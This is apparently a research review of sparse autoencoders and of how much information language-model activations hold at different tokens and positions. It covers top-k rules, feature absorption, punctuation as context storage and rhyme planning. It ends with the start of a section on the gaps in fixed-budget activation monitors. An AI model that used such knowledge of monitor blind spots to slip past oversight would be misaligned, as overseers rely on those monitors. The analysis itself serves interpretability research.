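| JumpReLU | $S_{ij} = 1$ if $a_{ij} > \theta_j$ | All that exceed the feature's threshold |
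| AdaptiveK | $\sum_j S_{ij} = k(c_i)$ | The $k(c_i)$ highest, where $c_i$ is a predicted complexity rating |

Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features at each token. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that a feature can therefore stop being active because other features outrank it, even if the evidence for it is as strong as before. Strictly, k is an upper limit, since features with negative scores don't count as active, but the number of active features falls below k only when k is large. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) report in *AdaptiveK* that in sample passages from Pythia-160M, the number always equalled k for values up to 320 and often fell short at 640.

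Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the limit from the token to the batch. During training, a token's count therefore depends on which other tokens happen to be in its batch. To remove this dependence afterwards, they replace the budget with a single threshold, the average over many batches of the lowest score that the rule kept. Mutual choice, which Ayonrinde developed at the same time, is nearly the same rule with an extra training loss for features that are rarely active. (BatchTopK also implicitly assumes that the counts at different tokens are independent, as *Priors in Time* (2025) shows.)

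In feature choice, each feature selects tokens instead of each token selecting features. A token's count is the number of features that select it. Ayonrinde found that features in existing dictionaries follow roughly the same law as words, with a few very common ones and many rare ones, and set the quotas accordingly:

$m_j \propto \dfrac{1}{(j+\beta)^{\alpha}}$

where $j$ is the feature's rank by frequency. For GPT-2, α is about 1 and β about 6.8, so the most common feature gets about 129 times as many tokens as the thousandth. Giving every feature the same quota worked much worse.

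*Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active features, with the same λ at every token. An additional feature therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than λ. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU partly because it lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

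Suppose four tokens need 5, 10, 20 and 45 features for an accurate reconstruction. A fixed count of 20 per token is 15 too many for the first, 10 too many for the second, right for the third, and 25 too few for the last. A total of 80 shared across the four tokens keeps the average at 20 but lets each token have the number it needs.

The shared budget only works this well if the 80 features that the tokens need also have the 80 highest scores. Ten redundant, high-scoring features of the first token can displace ten useful, lower-scoring features of the last token. Ayonrinde acknowledges that these rules rely on a feature's score being a good guide to its importance. Scores also depend on the length of the activation vector. Without bias terms, doubling the vector's length doubles every score, so more scores exceed a given threshold even though the vector's direction hasn't changed. Ayonrinde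 avoided this by scaling all activations to the same length.

### The opening marker

The number of active features varies widely between tokens when the autoencoder doesn't fix it. Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoder used a single feature for some activations and more than 80 for others. In Ayonrinde's results for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the distribution of feature counts has two peaks. Most tokens are in the peak at the higher count, and the other peak, at about ten features, comes from the marker that opens every text. Bussmann and colleagues also found a peak at low counts from this marker. They took this marker as an example of an activation that contains little information and so needs few features.

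The two peaks are weaker evidence of differences between tokens than they seem. The lower peak comes only from the marker, which has the same activation in every text and is counted once per text. Without the marker there would be one peak, and the spread around it may or may not reflect differences in content.

It is also surprising that the marker has ten active features, since it is the easiest possible case. Its activation never changes, so it needs only one feature, as Ayonrinde points out. The extra nine take little away from the other tokens. If every 64-token training text begins with the marker, sharing those nine among the other 63 tokens would give each one only a seventh of a feature.

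Delisle and Tan (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of the ten models they examined, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lies along a single direction, because the models produce enormous values at a few tokens, such as the opening marker. One feature pointing in that direction could reconstruct this part of the activation, but several features that point partly in that direction could do so equally well if their other components cancel. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0), which a single feature along the first axis could also produce. Nothing in TopK favors the single feature if both solutions fit within the limit.

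Each of their dictionaries contained 38 to 106 features that shared the dominant direction in this way, and another training run produced an almost entirely different set. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 features shared it, and they were active almost only at the opening marker. The marker's activation is always the same, so most of these features must be active there together, which would take up nearly all of the 64 active features that the rule allowed.

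When Delisle and Tan started training a dictionary on GPT-2 with one feature already pointing in the dominant direction, the median number of features sharing that direction fell from 65 to one. The unexplained share of the remaining variance rose slightly, from 0.149 to 0.165. The model was the same in both cases, so the number of features that describe this direction depends on the dictionary's training. Ayonrinde's ten features may have the same cause, although scaling the activations to equal length should have weakened the effect.

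### Small gains at equal average counts

If some tokens need more features than others, letting the count vary should improve reconstruction without raising the average. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK, which lets the count vary, gave better reconstructions than TopK in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also gave better reconstructions than JumpReLU, another method that lets the count vary, at every average count they tested. But when the reconstructions replaced the model's own activations, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the lowest average, 16 features per token.

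Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, compared both rules with a third approach, in which a small network predicts how many features each activation needs:

$\hat{k}(x) = k_{\max}\,\sigma(\text{MLP}(x))$

Here MLP is the network and σ is the logistic function. The network learns together with the autoencoder. A penalty keeps the average count near a target but leaves the network free to distribute features between activations. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the fraction of variance explained first and the average count in brackets:

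| Target count | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 (20.0) | 0.831 (19.5) | 0.821 (18.0) |
| 40 | 0.857 (40.0) | 0.857 (38.3) | 0.846 (36.7) |
| 80 | 0.882 (80.0) | 0.882 (75.6) | 0.874 (74.4) |
| 160 | 0.904 (160.0) | 0.904 (150.6) | 0.891 (152.7) |
| 320 | 0.927 (320.0) | 0.928 (302.3) | 0.920 (302.4) |

BatchTopK does about as well as TopK with 3% to 6% fewer active features. SoftSAE does slightly worse than both, only partly because it uses fewer active features.

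It would be tempting to conclude that all tokens need about the same number of features, but reconstruction is a poor test of this. In the table, doubling the count raises the fraction of variance explained by roughly 0.025. Suppose that this is an average, and that each doubling adds 0.0375 at half of the tokens and 0.0125 at the other half. With an average of 40 features, the best allocation gives 60 to each token in the first group and 20 to each token in the second. Compared with giving every token 40, the gain is

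$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0375 \times \log_2 \tfrac{60}{40} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0125 \times \log_2 \tfrac{20}{40} \approx 0.005$

So even if half of the tokens should get three times as many features as the others, giving them that many would hardly change the overall score. BatchTopK's small advantage is therefore compatible with both large and small differences between tokens.

Changing the rule after training gives equally ambiguous results. Gao and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, so that the number of active features could vary. If the dictionary had been trained to work with several values of k at once, reconstruction was nearly identical with a fixed and a varying number. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) also found no significant difference. The largest change was for a dictionary trained with TopK, whose fraction of variance explained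 fell from 0.858 to 0.851.

The fraction of variance explained can also hide large errors. One of Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, for Qwen-2.5-7B, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A rule could score well on such a model by describing a few extreme activations accurately, even if it described ordinary tokens badly.

### AdaptiveK and its complexity ratings

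AdaptiveK sets the count by how complex the text is, in three steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rates passages of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 10. The rating combines vocabulary, syntax, density of ideas, specialised knowledge, logical structure and dependence on outside context. Even the proportion of passive sentences is one of the criteria for syntax.
2. A linear probe learns to predict the rating from the activation at the passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.72 on 10,000 test passages, so the probe accounts for about half of the variance in the ratings. A nonlinear network reached only 0.74.
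3. A fixed formula turns the predicted rating $c$ into a count.

With ratings from 0 to 10, the formula is

$k(c) = k_{\min} + \dfrac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(c/10 - 0.5)}}$

Yao and colleagues set the minimum to 20, the maximum to 320 and the steepness s to 6. A predicted rating of 0 then gives 34 features, a rating of 5 gives 170, and a rating of 10 gives 306.

They report that more complex texts activate more features, and that the relationship becomes more nearly linear in larger models. But the formula guarantees that the count rises with the predicted rating. We can check this with the six example passages in the paper:

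| GPT-4.1-mini's rating | Probe's prediction | Count from the formula | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.18 | 95 | 95 |
| 3.5 | 4.26 | 137 | 137 |
| 5.2 | 5.39 | 187 | 187 |
| 6.2 | 6.05 | 216 | 216 |
| 9.1 | 9.19 | 298 | 242 |
| 9.6 | 8.91 | 294 | 294 |

In five of the six cases, the number of active features is exactly what the formula gives, so it adds no information to the probe's prediction. If GPT-4.1-mini had guessed each author's age instead of rating complexity, and a probe could predict those guesses, the same procedure would have produced more active features for older authors. In the sixth case, a passage about supersymmetry in particle physics, the formula allowed 298 features, but only 242 had positive scores. This is the only count in the table that depends on the dictionary.

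The better correlation in larger models isn't independent evidence either. It shows that a linear probe predicts GPT-4.1-mini's complexity ratings more accurately from those models' activations. The activations therefore contain information about how complex a passage is, but this doesn't show that activations from complex passages contain more information.

The reconstruction results could provide the missing evidence, because the formula doesn't guarantee them. AdaptiveK reconstructed activations more accurately than seven other methods at equal average counts. All the methods trained on the same 250,000 activations, which is very few for the field. But AdaptiveK also differs from the others in ways unrelated to complexity. It trains one dictionary on a wide range of counts, uses its own mixture of penalties and ends with a stage that adjusts the probe and the autoencoder together. A good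 control would keep all of this and shuffle the counts among the passages. If AdaptiveK still beat the other methods by as much, the complexity ratings would not explain its advantage.

One experiment by Yao and colleagues comes close to testing the ratings. On Gemma-2-2B, they varied the steepness s, which controls how strongly the count depends on the predicted rating. Counts ranged from 143 to 225 with s = 2 and from 58 to 315 with s = 12. The fraction of variance explained rose only from 0.738 to 0.742, and they conclude that the method is robust to this setting.

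However, the average count also rose, from 188 to 232. In the runs with larger budgets, each doubling of the average count added about 0.048, so this increase should have added about 0.015 by itself, but the actual gain was 0.004. Widening the gap between simple and complex passages therefore seems to have made reconstruction slightly worse at an equal average. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of this, but it isn't what we would expect if complex passages needed many more features.

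The rating also describes a passage of 1,024 tokens, while the autoencoder trains only on the activation at the last token, which may be a comma. On Gemma-2-9B, the number of active features was 267 at the tenth token of a text and 290 at the thousandth. AdaptiveK can tell a physics paper from a children's story, but its ratings give it no training signal for distinguishing a difficult word from an easy one in the same paper.

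SoftSAE gives more convincing evidence of a link between complexity and count, because its network receives no ratings and learns only from the reconstruction error and the penalty on the average count. Stępień and colleagues report higher counts for texts that require more context and knowledge, and for images that contain several objects or writing, although this evidence rests on selected examples. Covering part of an image with a black rectangle lowered the count less than blurring it did. Stępień and colleagues suggest that the network partly responds to sharp edges as if they were content.

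### How the dictionary changes the count

In all these methods, someone has to choose the average number of features active per token, either directly or through a penalty. So at best, we can compare the counts for different tokens under one dictionary and then check whether the tokens rank in the same order under another.

The average number of active features chosen for an autoencoder affects which features it learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an average of 11 active features recovered the known features correctly. One with an average of 5 learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together. Training favoured these mixtures because they gave a better reconstruction than the true features did under the same limit, with a squared error of 2.73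 compared with 4.88. This is another reason to be cautious when interpreting reconstruction gains at equal average counts.

Real models have no list of true features to compare a dictionary with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the dictionary's directions overlap. Directions that mix several features tend to overlap more. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this measure pointed to an average of around 200 active features per token, which was also where simple classifiers using only a few features worked best. Many public dictionaries have averages below 100, even for large models. The measure is better at ruling out averages that are clearly too low than at finding the optimum. At high averages, some features may be active too often while others are still not active often enough.

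The count can also be lower than the number of things the model represents when features are related. The word "red" implies a colour, so an activation at "red" might contain both a general direction for colours and a specific one for red. A dictionary can represent both with one active feature instead of two if its "red" feature includes the general direction and a separate feature covers colours other than red. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examines this effect, called feature absorption, and reproduces it in a small artificial example where one feature is active only when another is. Absorption occurred even with BatchTopK, which has no explicit penalty on active features.

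A related problem is splitting, where a larger dictionary can have many specific features in place of one general feature. Ayonrinde mentions dictionaries with dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Where a smaller dictionary uses two features, say "the letter P" and "the start of a surname", a larger one might use a single feature for P at the start of a surname. The same activation then gets a lower count, as with the separate features for "only A", "only B" and "both" in the earlier example. If the larger dictionary has specific features for common combinations but not for rare ones, the count falls at some tokens and stays the same at others, which can change how those tokens rank by count.

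Some properties don't divide into separate features. If the possible values of a property lie on a circle, as the days of the week might, a dictionary can cover the circle with any number of directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle. Adding features kept lowering the loss slightly, even when there were already dozens, and each feature became active on a smaller part of the circle. A point exactly on one of these directions needs only that feature, but a point halfway between two may need both, so the number of features active at a token would depend on where the dictionary happened to place its directions.

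In a simulation with one such common property, a dictionary of 100 million features used so many of them on that property that it found only 3 million distinct features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this. When the artificial data varied in strength as well as direction, their autoencoders didn't keep adding features for the same property.

Dense features, which are active at a large share of tokens, make counts look more alike. For example, if ten features are active everywhere, two tokens with 5 and 20 other features have counts of 15 and 30. The second count is only twice the first, although the second token has four times as many other features. Leaving dense features out of the count could discard real information, because Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many of them track properties such as the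 position in the text or the part of speech. When they removed the corresponding directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, few new dense features appeared, which suggests that dense features are not just artefacts of training. Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. If one member of such a pair is active at nearly every token, the pair adds one to nearly every count, whatever the value of the property it describes.

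### Common tokens have lower counts

Token frequency in the training data is a bigger problem for comparisons because its effect varies from token to token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined a public dictionary for GPT-2 Small and found that more frequent tokens had fewer active features and lower reconstruction errors. They attribute this to the autoencoder memorising the most common tokens and short phrases, which occur so often in training that it learns dedicated features for them, while rarer tokens share features. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the dictionary's features mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

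A common word may have few active features because the dictionary has a feature specifically for it, whether or not the model represents less information there. The same would apply to a technical term if the autoencoder trained mainly on technical papers. Training two dictionaries on the same model, one with news articles and one with physics papers, would show how large the effect is. If "supersymmetry" had many active features under the first dictionary and few under the second, the difference couldn't come from the model.

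Dooms and Wilhelm reduced the problem by adding to the autoencoder a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The table supplies a basic reconstruction of the token, and the features describe only what the context adds. Autoencoders with the table reached the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active features. Their feature counts should better indicate how much an activation contains beyond the identity of its own token, although common phrases could still have lower counts than rare ones.

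The features a dictionary learns also vary between training runs. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, only 44% to 68% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in another that differed only in its random starting point. The number of features active at each token could still be the same in both. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that individual features change from run to run while the directions they cover together largely stay the same, which is consistent with stable counts.

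To test directly whether the number of active features at a token reflects something about the model's activations, we could train many dictionaries on one layer of one model, varying their size, average number of active features, training text and random starting point. We could then check whether they rank the same tokens in the same order by number of active features. A high rank correlation would suggest that the number does reflect something about the activations, although the dictionaries could also agree because of effects they all share, such as memorisation of common words.

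Holding accuracy constant instead of the threshold would also help. For each token, one could add features from highest score to lowest until the reconstruction error falls below a set level, and count the features added. A token that the dictionary describes badly would then get a high count or never reach the required accuracy, instead of looking simple because few of its scores pass the threshold.

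## How position in the text and the kind of token matter

A count of active features depends on a dictionary, but we can avoid using one by collecting activations from many texts and measuring how many directions they vary in. This number rises later in the text, which might mean that later activations hold more information. The kind of token also matters. Several experiments suggest that models store context at full stops, line breaks and question marks.

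### Intrinsic and linear dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. The points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number, the angle, specifies where a point is on the circle. Their linear dimension is two, because no straight line contains them all.

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured the intrinsic and linear dimensions of language models' activations. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. If the points lie evenly within each small neighbourhood, the share of points whose ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. Half of the ratios are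 therefore above 2 on a line but only above about 1.07 in ten dimensions, where volume grows much faster with distance. The estimate is the value of $d$ that best fits the observed ratios. For linear dimension, they counted the directions needed to cover 99% of the variance.

In the larger models, the linear dimension was in the thousands, and it grew in proportion to the length of the activation vectors. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens and didn't depend on their length.

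Most of these activations came from artificial 17-word sentences with 12 places that were each filled by one of 50 words. In some versions, neighbouring places changed only together, which cut the number of free choices from 12 to as few as three. Sentence length and word frequency stayed the same, but in trained models the intrinsic dimension fell, so it reflected how freely the sentences in the collection varied.

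### Later positions span more directions

*Priors in Time* applies the idea to positions in ordinary text. The experimenters ran Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and compared activations at the same position in different texts. They call their result intrinsic dimension, but their statistic is a linear measure:

$U(t) = \dfrac{M^2 - M}{\lVert G_t \rVert_F^2 - M}$

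Here $M$ is the number of texts, $G_t$ is the table of cosine similarities between their activations at position $t$, and $\lVert G_t \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting $M$ removes each activation's similarity to itself. The statistic is therefore one divided by the average squared similarity between activations from different texts. If this average is 0.01, the dimension is 100.

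The dimension rose steadily with position in both models. For Gemma-2-2B on web text, it ranged from roughly 90 to 120. These absolute values mean little, because other plots in the paper show values of about 6 to 10 for the same statistic and model. The gap could arise if all activations share a component and only some plots subtract the mean first. If any two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.33, the statistic can't exceed about 9 without that subtraction.

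As a control, the experimenters shuffled the activations within each text, so that one from position 300 might land at position 5. The dimension then stayed nearly flat across positions. This result was almost guaranteed, because after the shuffle every position has the same mixture of early and late activations. The control confirms that the rise comes from the order of the activations, but it doesn't explain why the rise happens.

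A second experiment measured how closely each activation could be approximated by a weighted sum of the preceding activations in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, these sums accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Additional context helped less and less. One fitted curve gives 59% for 100 tokens and 76% for 500. So activations late in a text differ widely from those in other texts, but they consist mostly of directions that appeared earlier in their own text.

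The 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, so 500 random directions would account for about 22% of the variance of a random vector, and 2,304 independent directions would reproduce any vector exactly. Real activations also concentrate in a limited number of directions, which 500 activations from an unrelated text might cover almost as well as 500 from the same text. The paper's plots include a baseline with random directions, but activations from an unrelated text would be a stricter baseline. The method also picks the best combination after seeing the activation, so it doesn't predict the activation.

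### What sparse autoencoders assume about position

From these results, *Priors in Time* argues that standard sparse autoencoders rest on a false assumption. In Bayesian terms, minimising their training loss is the same as looking for the most probable features, with the reconstruction error as the likelihood and the penalty on features as the prior, which is what one expects of the features before seeing the activation. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product:

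$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$

where $z_t$ contains the feature strengths at token $t$ and $R$ is the penalty. Rules that limit the count directly, such as TopK, contribute a similar factor for each token. Every token has the same factor, and no factor involves two tokens. The prior therefore treats tokens as independent, and it expects the same distribution of active-feature counts at position 5 as at position 500. If later activations contain more concepts than the budget allows, the autoencoder will miss some of them.

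The harm from a false assumption about position depends on the rule. TopK imposes the same number of active features on every token. JumpReLU and BatchTopK let the number vary with the data, even when the prior assumes otherwise, so a false assumption doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong count.

To address this, *Priors in Time* splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. An attention layer builds the predictable part as a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse encoder then describes the remainder, and the limit on active features applies only to this new part. The result is called a Temporal SAE, or Temporal Feature Analysis in an earlier version of the paper.

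The experimenters trained it on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. These are the fractions of variance explained on three kinds of text:

| Text | BatchTopK | Temporal SAE | Its predictable part alone | Its new part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Web pages | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The split separates two kinds of content, though it doesn't improve reconstruction much. The predictable part changes slowly. In stories with clear-cut events, it was similar at tokens within one event and dissimilar across events, while standard autoencoders mostly tracked fast changes from token to token. The predictable part also varied in 20 to 30 directions, compared with about 400 for the new part.

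The predictable part makes up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length, but by itself it explains at most 17% of the variance. Much of it is probably close to constant, since a constant component adds length but no variance. Its share of the length therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of what a model represents at a token is old information. This part is also not entirely predictable from earlier tokens, because the attention layer uses the current activation to select which of them to draw on.

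The new part is more interesting for comparing tokens, because counting its features could show how much "least" adds after "Last but not", rather than how much the activation contains in total. But the Temporal SAE still relies on the assumption that this count is the same for every token. A version that uses TopK would give "least" as many new features as a surprising name.

### Varied states and full states

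*Priors in Time* concludes from the rising dimension of activations that they become denser and contain more information later in a text. This doesn't follow, because the dimension measures how much activations at one position differ between texts, which may not match how much information any one of them contains.

The dimension can fall even when each activation contains more features. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally strong features at right angles to one another. If every activation contains one feature, picked at random, the statistic is 1,000. If every activation contains 50 random features, it falls to about 294, because two activations now usually have a few features in common.

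The same is true of Lee and colleagues' sentences in real models. A given 17-word sentence produces the same activations whether it belongs to the collection with 12 free choices or the one with three. The dimension changes only because the other sentences in the collection differ.

The rise with position could therefore come entirely from texts becoming more different from each other. At the opening marker, all texts have the same activation. One token later, they differ only in their first word. By the hundredth token, one text may be a recipe and another a court ruling, so their activations point in different directions even if each contains the same number of features. To test whether each activation also contains more features at later positions, one could take a single kind of token, such as commas, and count how many features are needed to reconstruct its activation to a set accuracy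 at positions 10, 100 and 500.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, also measured variety within a single prompt, using an entropy that is zero if all the activations point the same way and highest if they are all at right angles to each other. In Pythia-410M, this entropy grew with the length of random prompts, but each additional token added less than the one before. Some slowing is inevitable, because the entropy of $L$ activations can't exceed $\log L$. Repeating a token many times lowered the entropy in the middle layers, which is better evidence that a token adds less when the text has already supplied its content.

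### More context and less computation

Computation density, the share of the network's connections that a prediction needs, seems to move in the opposite direction. It fell as the context grew in three of the five models that Kervadec and colleagues tested. The two results are compatible because a longer context makes texts more different from one another and also makes the next word easier to guess. Late in a detective story, a model's activations may be very different from those for a recipe, yet predicting "Holmes" after "Sherlock" takes little computation. The model has already computed much of what it needs at earlier tokens, and attention only has to retrieve the results. Density is also only a share, so it can fall while the number of connections rises.

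*Priors in Time* also followed texts for 500 tokens, whereas the texts in the density experiment reached only about 50. The density experiment also confounds length with authorship. People wrote the prompts, but the models wrote the rest, choosing only from the most likely tokens that together had 60% of the probability. In all five models, density was higher just after the prompt, and Kervadec and colleagues suggest that human writing may take denser processing than a model's own output. The share of the context that the model wrote itself grows with every token, which could lower density even if length had no effect. Running the models on human texts of the same length would separate the effects of length and authorship.

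In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, the same team (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) revised its estimates of density using a better method of selecting connections, which compares each vector only with the others that feed into the same point of the network. In ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token, compared with the 30% they had reported earlier for OLMo2-7B. About 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability, and the rest of the distribution required far more. The earlier conclusion that computation is generally dense therefore came largely from the selection method. With the new method, density was still somewhat higher when the model was uncertain, with an average correlation of 0.22, and when the most likely next token was rare. The main results don't cover context length.

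### Removing punctuation and small words

Position aside, some kinds of token seem to hold more context than others. Razzhigaev and colleagues could rebuild the preceding text best from the activations at determiners and punctuation. To find out whether models rely on such tokens, they deleted them from the input of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One test was MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The other, BABILong, hides the facts needed for an answer in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. These are the average accuracies:

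| Removed from the input | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stopwords (common function words) | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Removing punctuation lowered the score by one point on MMLU and by four on the longer texts, as one would expect if punctuation stores context, but there are other explanations. Text without function words is unlike the training data, and removing them may change the meaning, since common stopword lists include "not". The study did not test deleting the same number of nouns or verbs, which might well lower the scores more.

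The last row was supposed to control for changes in meaning, because GPT-4o had instructions to remove only words and punctuation that didn't affect the meaning. But on BABILong, this careful removal lowered the scores of two models slightly more than removing every stopword and punctuation mark did. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 30.8% after the careful removal and 32.2% after the complete one. Lost storage can't explain that, so either the differences are partly noise or GPT-4o changed the long texts in other ways.

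Razzhigaev and colleagues also looked for a link with computation by fitting a single linear map from each layer to the next and measuring how far each token's activation departed from it. Tokens from which the earlier text was easy to rebuild tended to follow the map more closely, with correlations from 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B. This could mean that the activations with the most accessible context went through the simplest processing, the opposite of what we would expect if more computation meant more information. The correlation may also reflect how common the tokens are, because a map fitted to all tokens fits common ones best, and determiners and punctuation are among the most common.

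### Full stops and question marks inside the model

Changing activations inside the model is a cleaner test than deleting tokens, because the text stays the same. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* tested three models fine-tuned to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

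The GPT-2 result depends mostly on the question mark. In the last five layers, the model answered well with the question mark's activation alone, while the full stops alone were enough only in layer 7. In prompts like the one about Harry, the question mark is also the last token, so the model has to produce its answer from that token's activation. Any other token in that position might have worked as well.

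Swapping activations gives better evidence about full stops. The experimenters replaced the activation at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. If the full stop holds a summary of its sentence, the model should answer as if it had read about Ben. In DeepSeek, the share of such answers was around 20% in most layers but jumped to about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the swap had little effect on Gemma at any layer. Some models therefore seem to collect a sentence's information at its full stop in a few early layers, but this isn't a general rule.

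In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the same idea to save memory. They noticed that much of the attention in Llama-3-8B-Instruct goes to separators such as commas, full stops and line breaks. In their system, each token can attend only to the first few tokens of the text, all earlier separators and a window of recent tokens. On school maths problems with written-out solutions, this cut the stored keys and values of Llama-3-8B by more than half, with comparable performance and no further training.

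Strong attention to a separator is weak evidence by itself that the separator stores information, since it can be an attention sink that holds almost nothing. The memory savings are more convincing, because the model still needed some access to the earlier text. But the recent window may supply much of what a short maths problem needs, so long documents are a harder test. Chen and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the restriction, and these matched an ordinary transformer's loss with 28% less computation. This shows that a model can learn to condense each stretch of text into its separator if it has no alternative, but not that ordinary models do so.

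### Planning a rhyme at the end of a line

The information at a line break can concern words that the model will write much later. *What's the plan?* (2026) follows up observations by Lindsey and colleagues of a model planning its rhymes, using models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The method needs only averages:

1. Collect first lines of couplets that end in a rhyme for "pain", and others that end in a rhyme for "sick".
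2. Average the activations at the line break (or at the last word of the line) separately for each group, and subtract one average from the other.
3. Add the difference to the activation at that single token in a new poem, and let the model write the next line.

Changing this one activation can alter the rhyme the model produces several words later. A similar change at a question mark can alter the noun in an answer.

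Output entropy would not reveal this, because the next token after the line break is the first word of the new line, perhaps "And" or "The", and the rhyme hardly affects it. The activation therefore holds information that the model uses but that its next-token prediction barely reflects.

It is less clear whether this information is a plan. The two groups of lines already end in different sounds, so the difference between their averages may partly reflect how the previous line ended. A model could store that sound and choose a rhyme only at the end of the next line. A plan should also affect the words before the rhyme, because a line ending in "again" needs different wording from one ending in "rain". In either case, the activation at the line break influences text well beyond the next word.

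### Averaging over many tokens

If models spread information over several tokens, combining the activations at those tokens should recover more than reading the activation at any one. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) tested this with 1,024 image captions in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine each scene and let it write 128 tokens. Then they checked whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that looked similar according to a separate vision model. Qwen3-14B's average activation over all the generated tokens matched the images better than its activation at any single token.

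Wang and colleagues divided each answer into thirds and tried many weighted mixtures of them. Mixtures of all three did better than any third alone, so the gain didn't come from a single stretch of text. The same held for maths and science problems, where they compared activations with those for the correct solutions, and for proteins, where they used the proteins' structures.

Averaging the tokens of the prompt brought no such gain. The average scored 0.184, about the same as the best single tokens near the end of the prompt, while the generated tokens scored 0.410. A token's representation depends only on the text up to that point, so the first words of a caption can't reflect the rest of it, and including them dilutes the average. Generated tokens come after the whole caption and can reflect all of it. The answers also moved from general preamble to recalled facts and then to details of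 the scene, which the caption may only have implied.

Wang and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that different tokens hold complementary information. But averaging would also help if every token held the same information plus something specific to that token, such as the identity of the next word. If the shared and token-specific parts are equally large and the token-specific parts are unrelated, a single activation has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the shared part, and the average of 128 activations has one of 0.996. Wang and colleagues also warn that averaging can affect their score even when they pair captions with the wrong images.

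*Priors in Time* splits activations into a predictable part and a new part, which suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. Averaging across tokens should preserve the slowly changing part of the activations and cancel most of the rest. If the predictable part at one late token matched the images as well as the average does, the tokens would mostly be repeating the same content. If it matched them less well, some of the meaning would be spread across the answer and couldn't be recovered from any single token.

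## Monitors that summarise every activation in a fixed size

People can't read 4,096 numbers at every token, so monitoring a model through its activations requires condensing them. Many tools that do this are fixed-budget monitors, which use the same number of features, words or calculations for every token. If some activations hold more information than others, a budget that is large enough for one token may be too small for the next.

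### What a fixed summary leaves out

Like a TopK autoencoder, a monitor that keeps only the 16 strongest features of each activation drops the weakest ones, and it drops the most from activations that have the most features.

For a rough idea of the sizes involved, assume that the features point at right angles to one another and that the squared strength of the feature ranked r is proportional to 1/r. The 16 strongest then make up this share of the squared length of an activation with n features:

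$\dfrac{\sum_{r=1}^{16} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{n} 1/r}$

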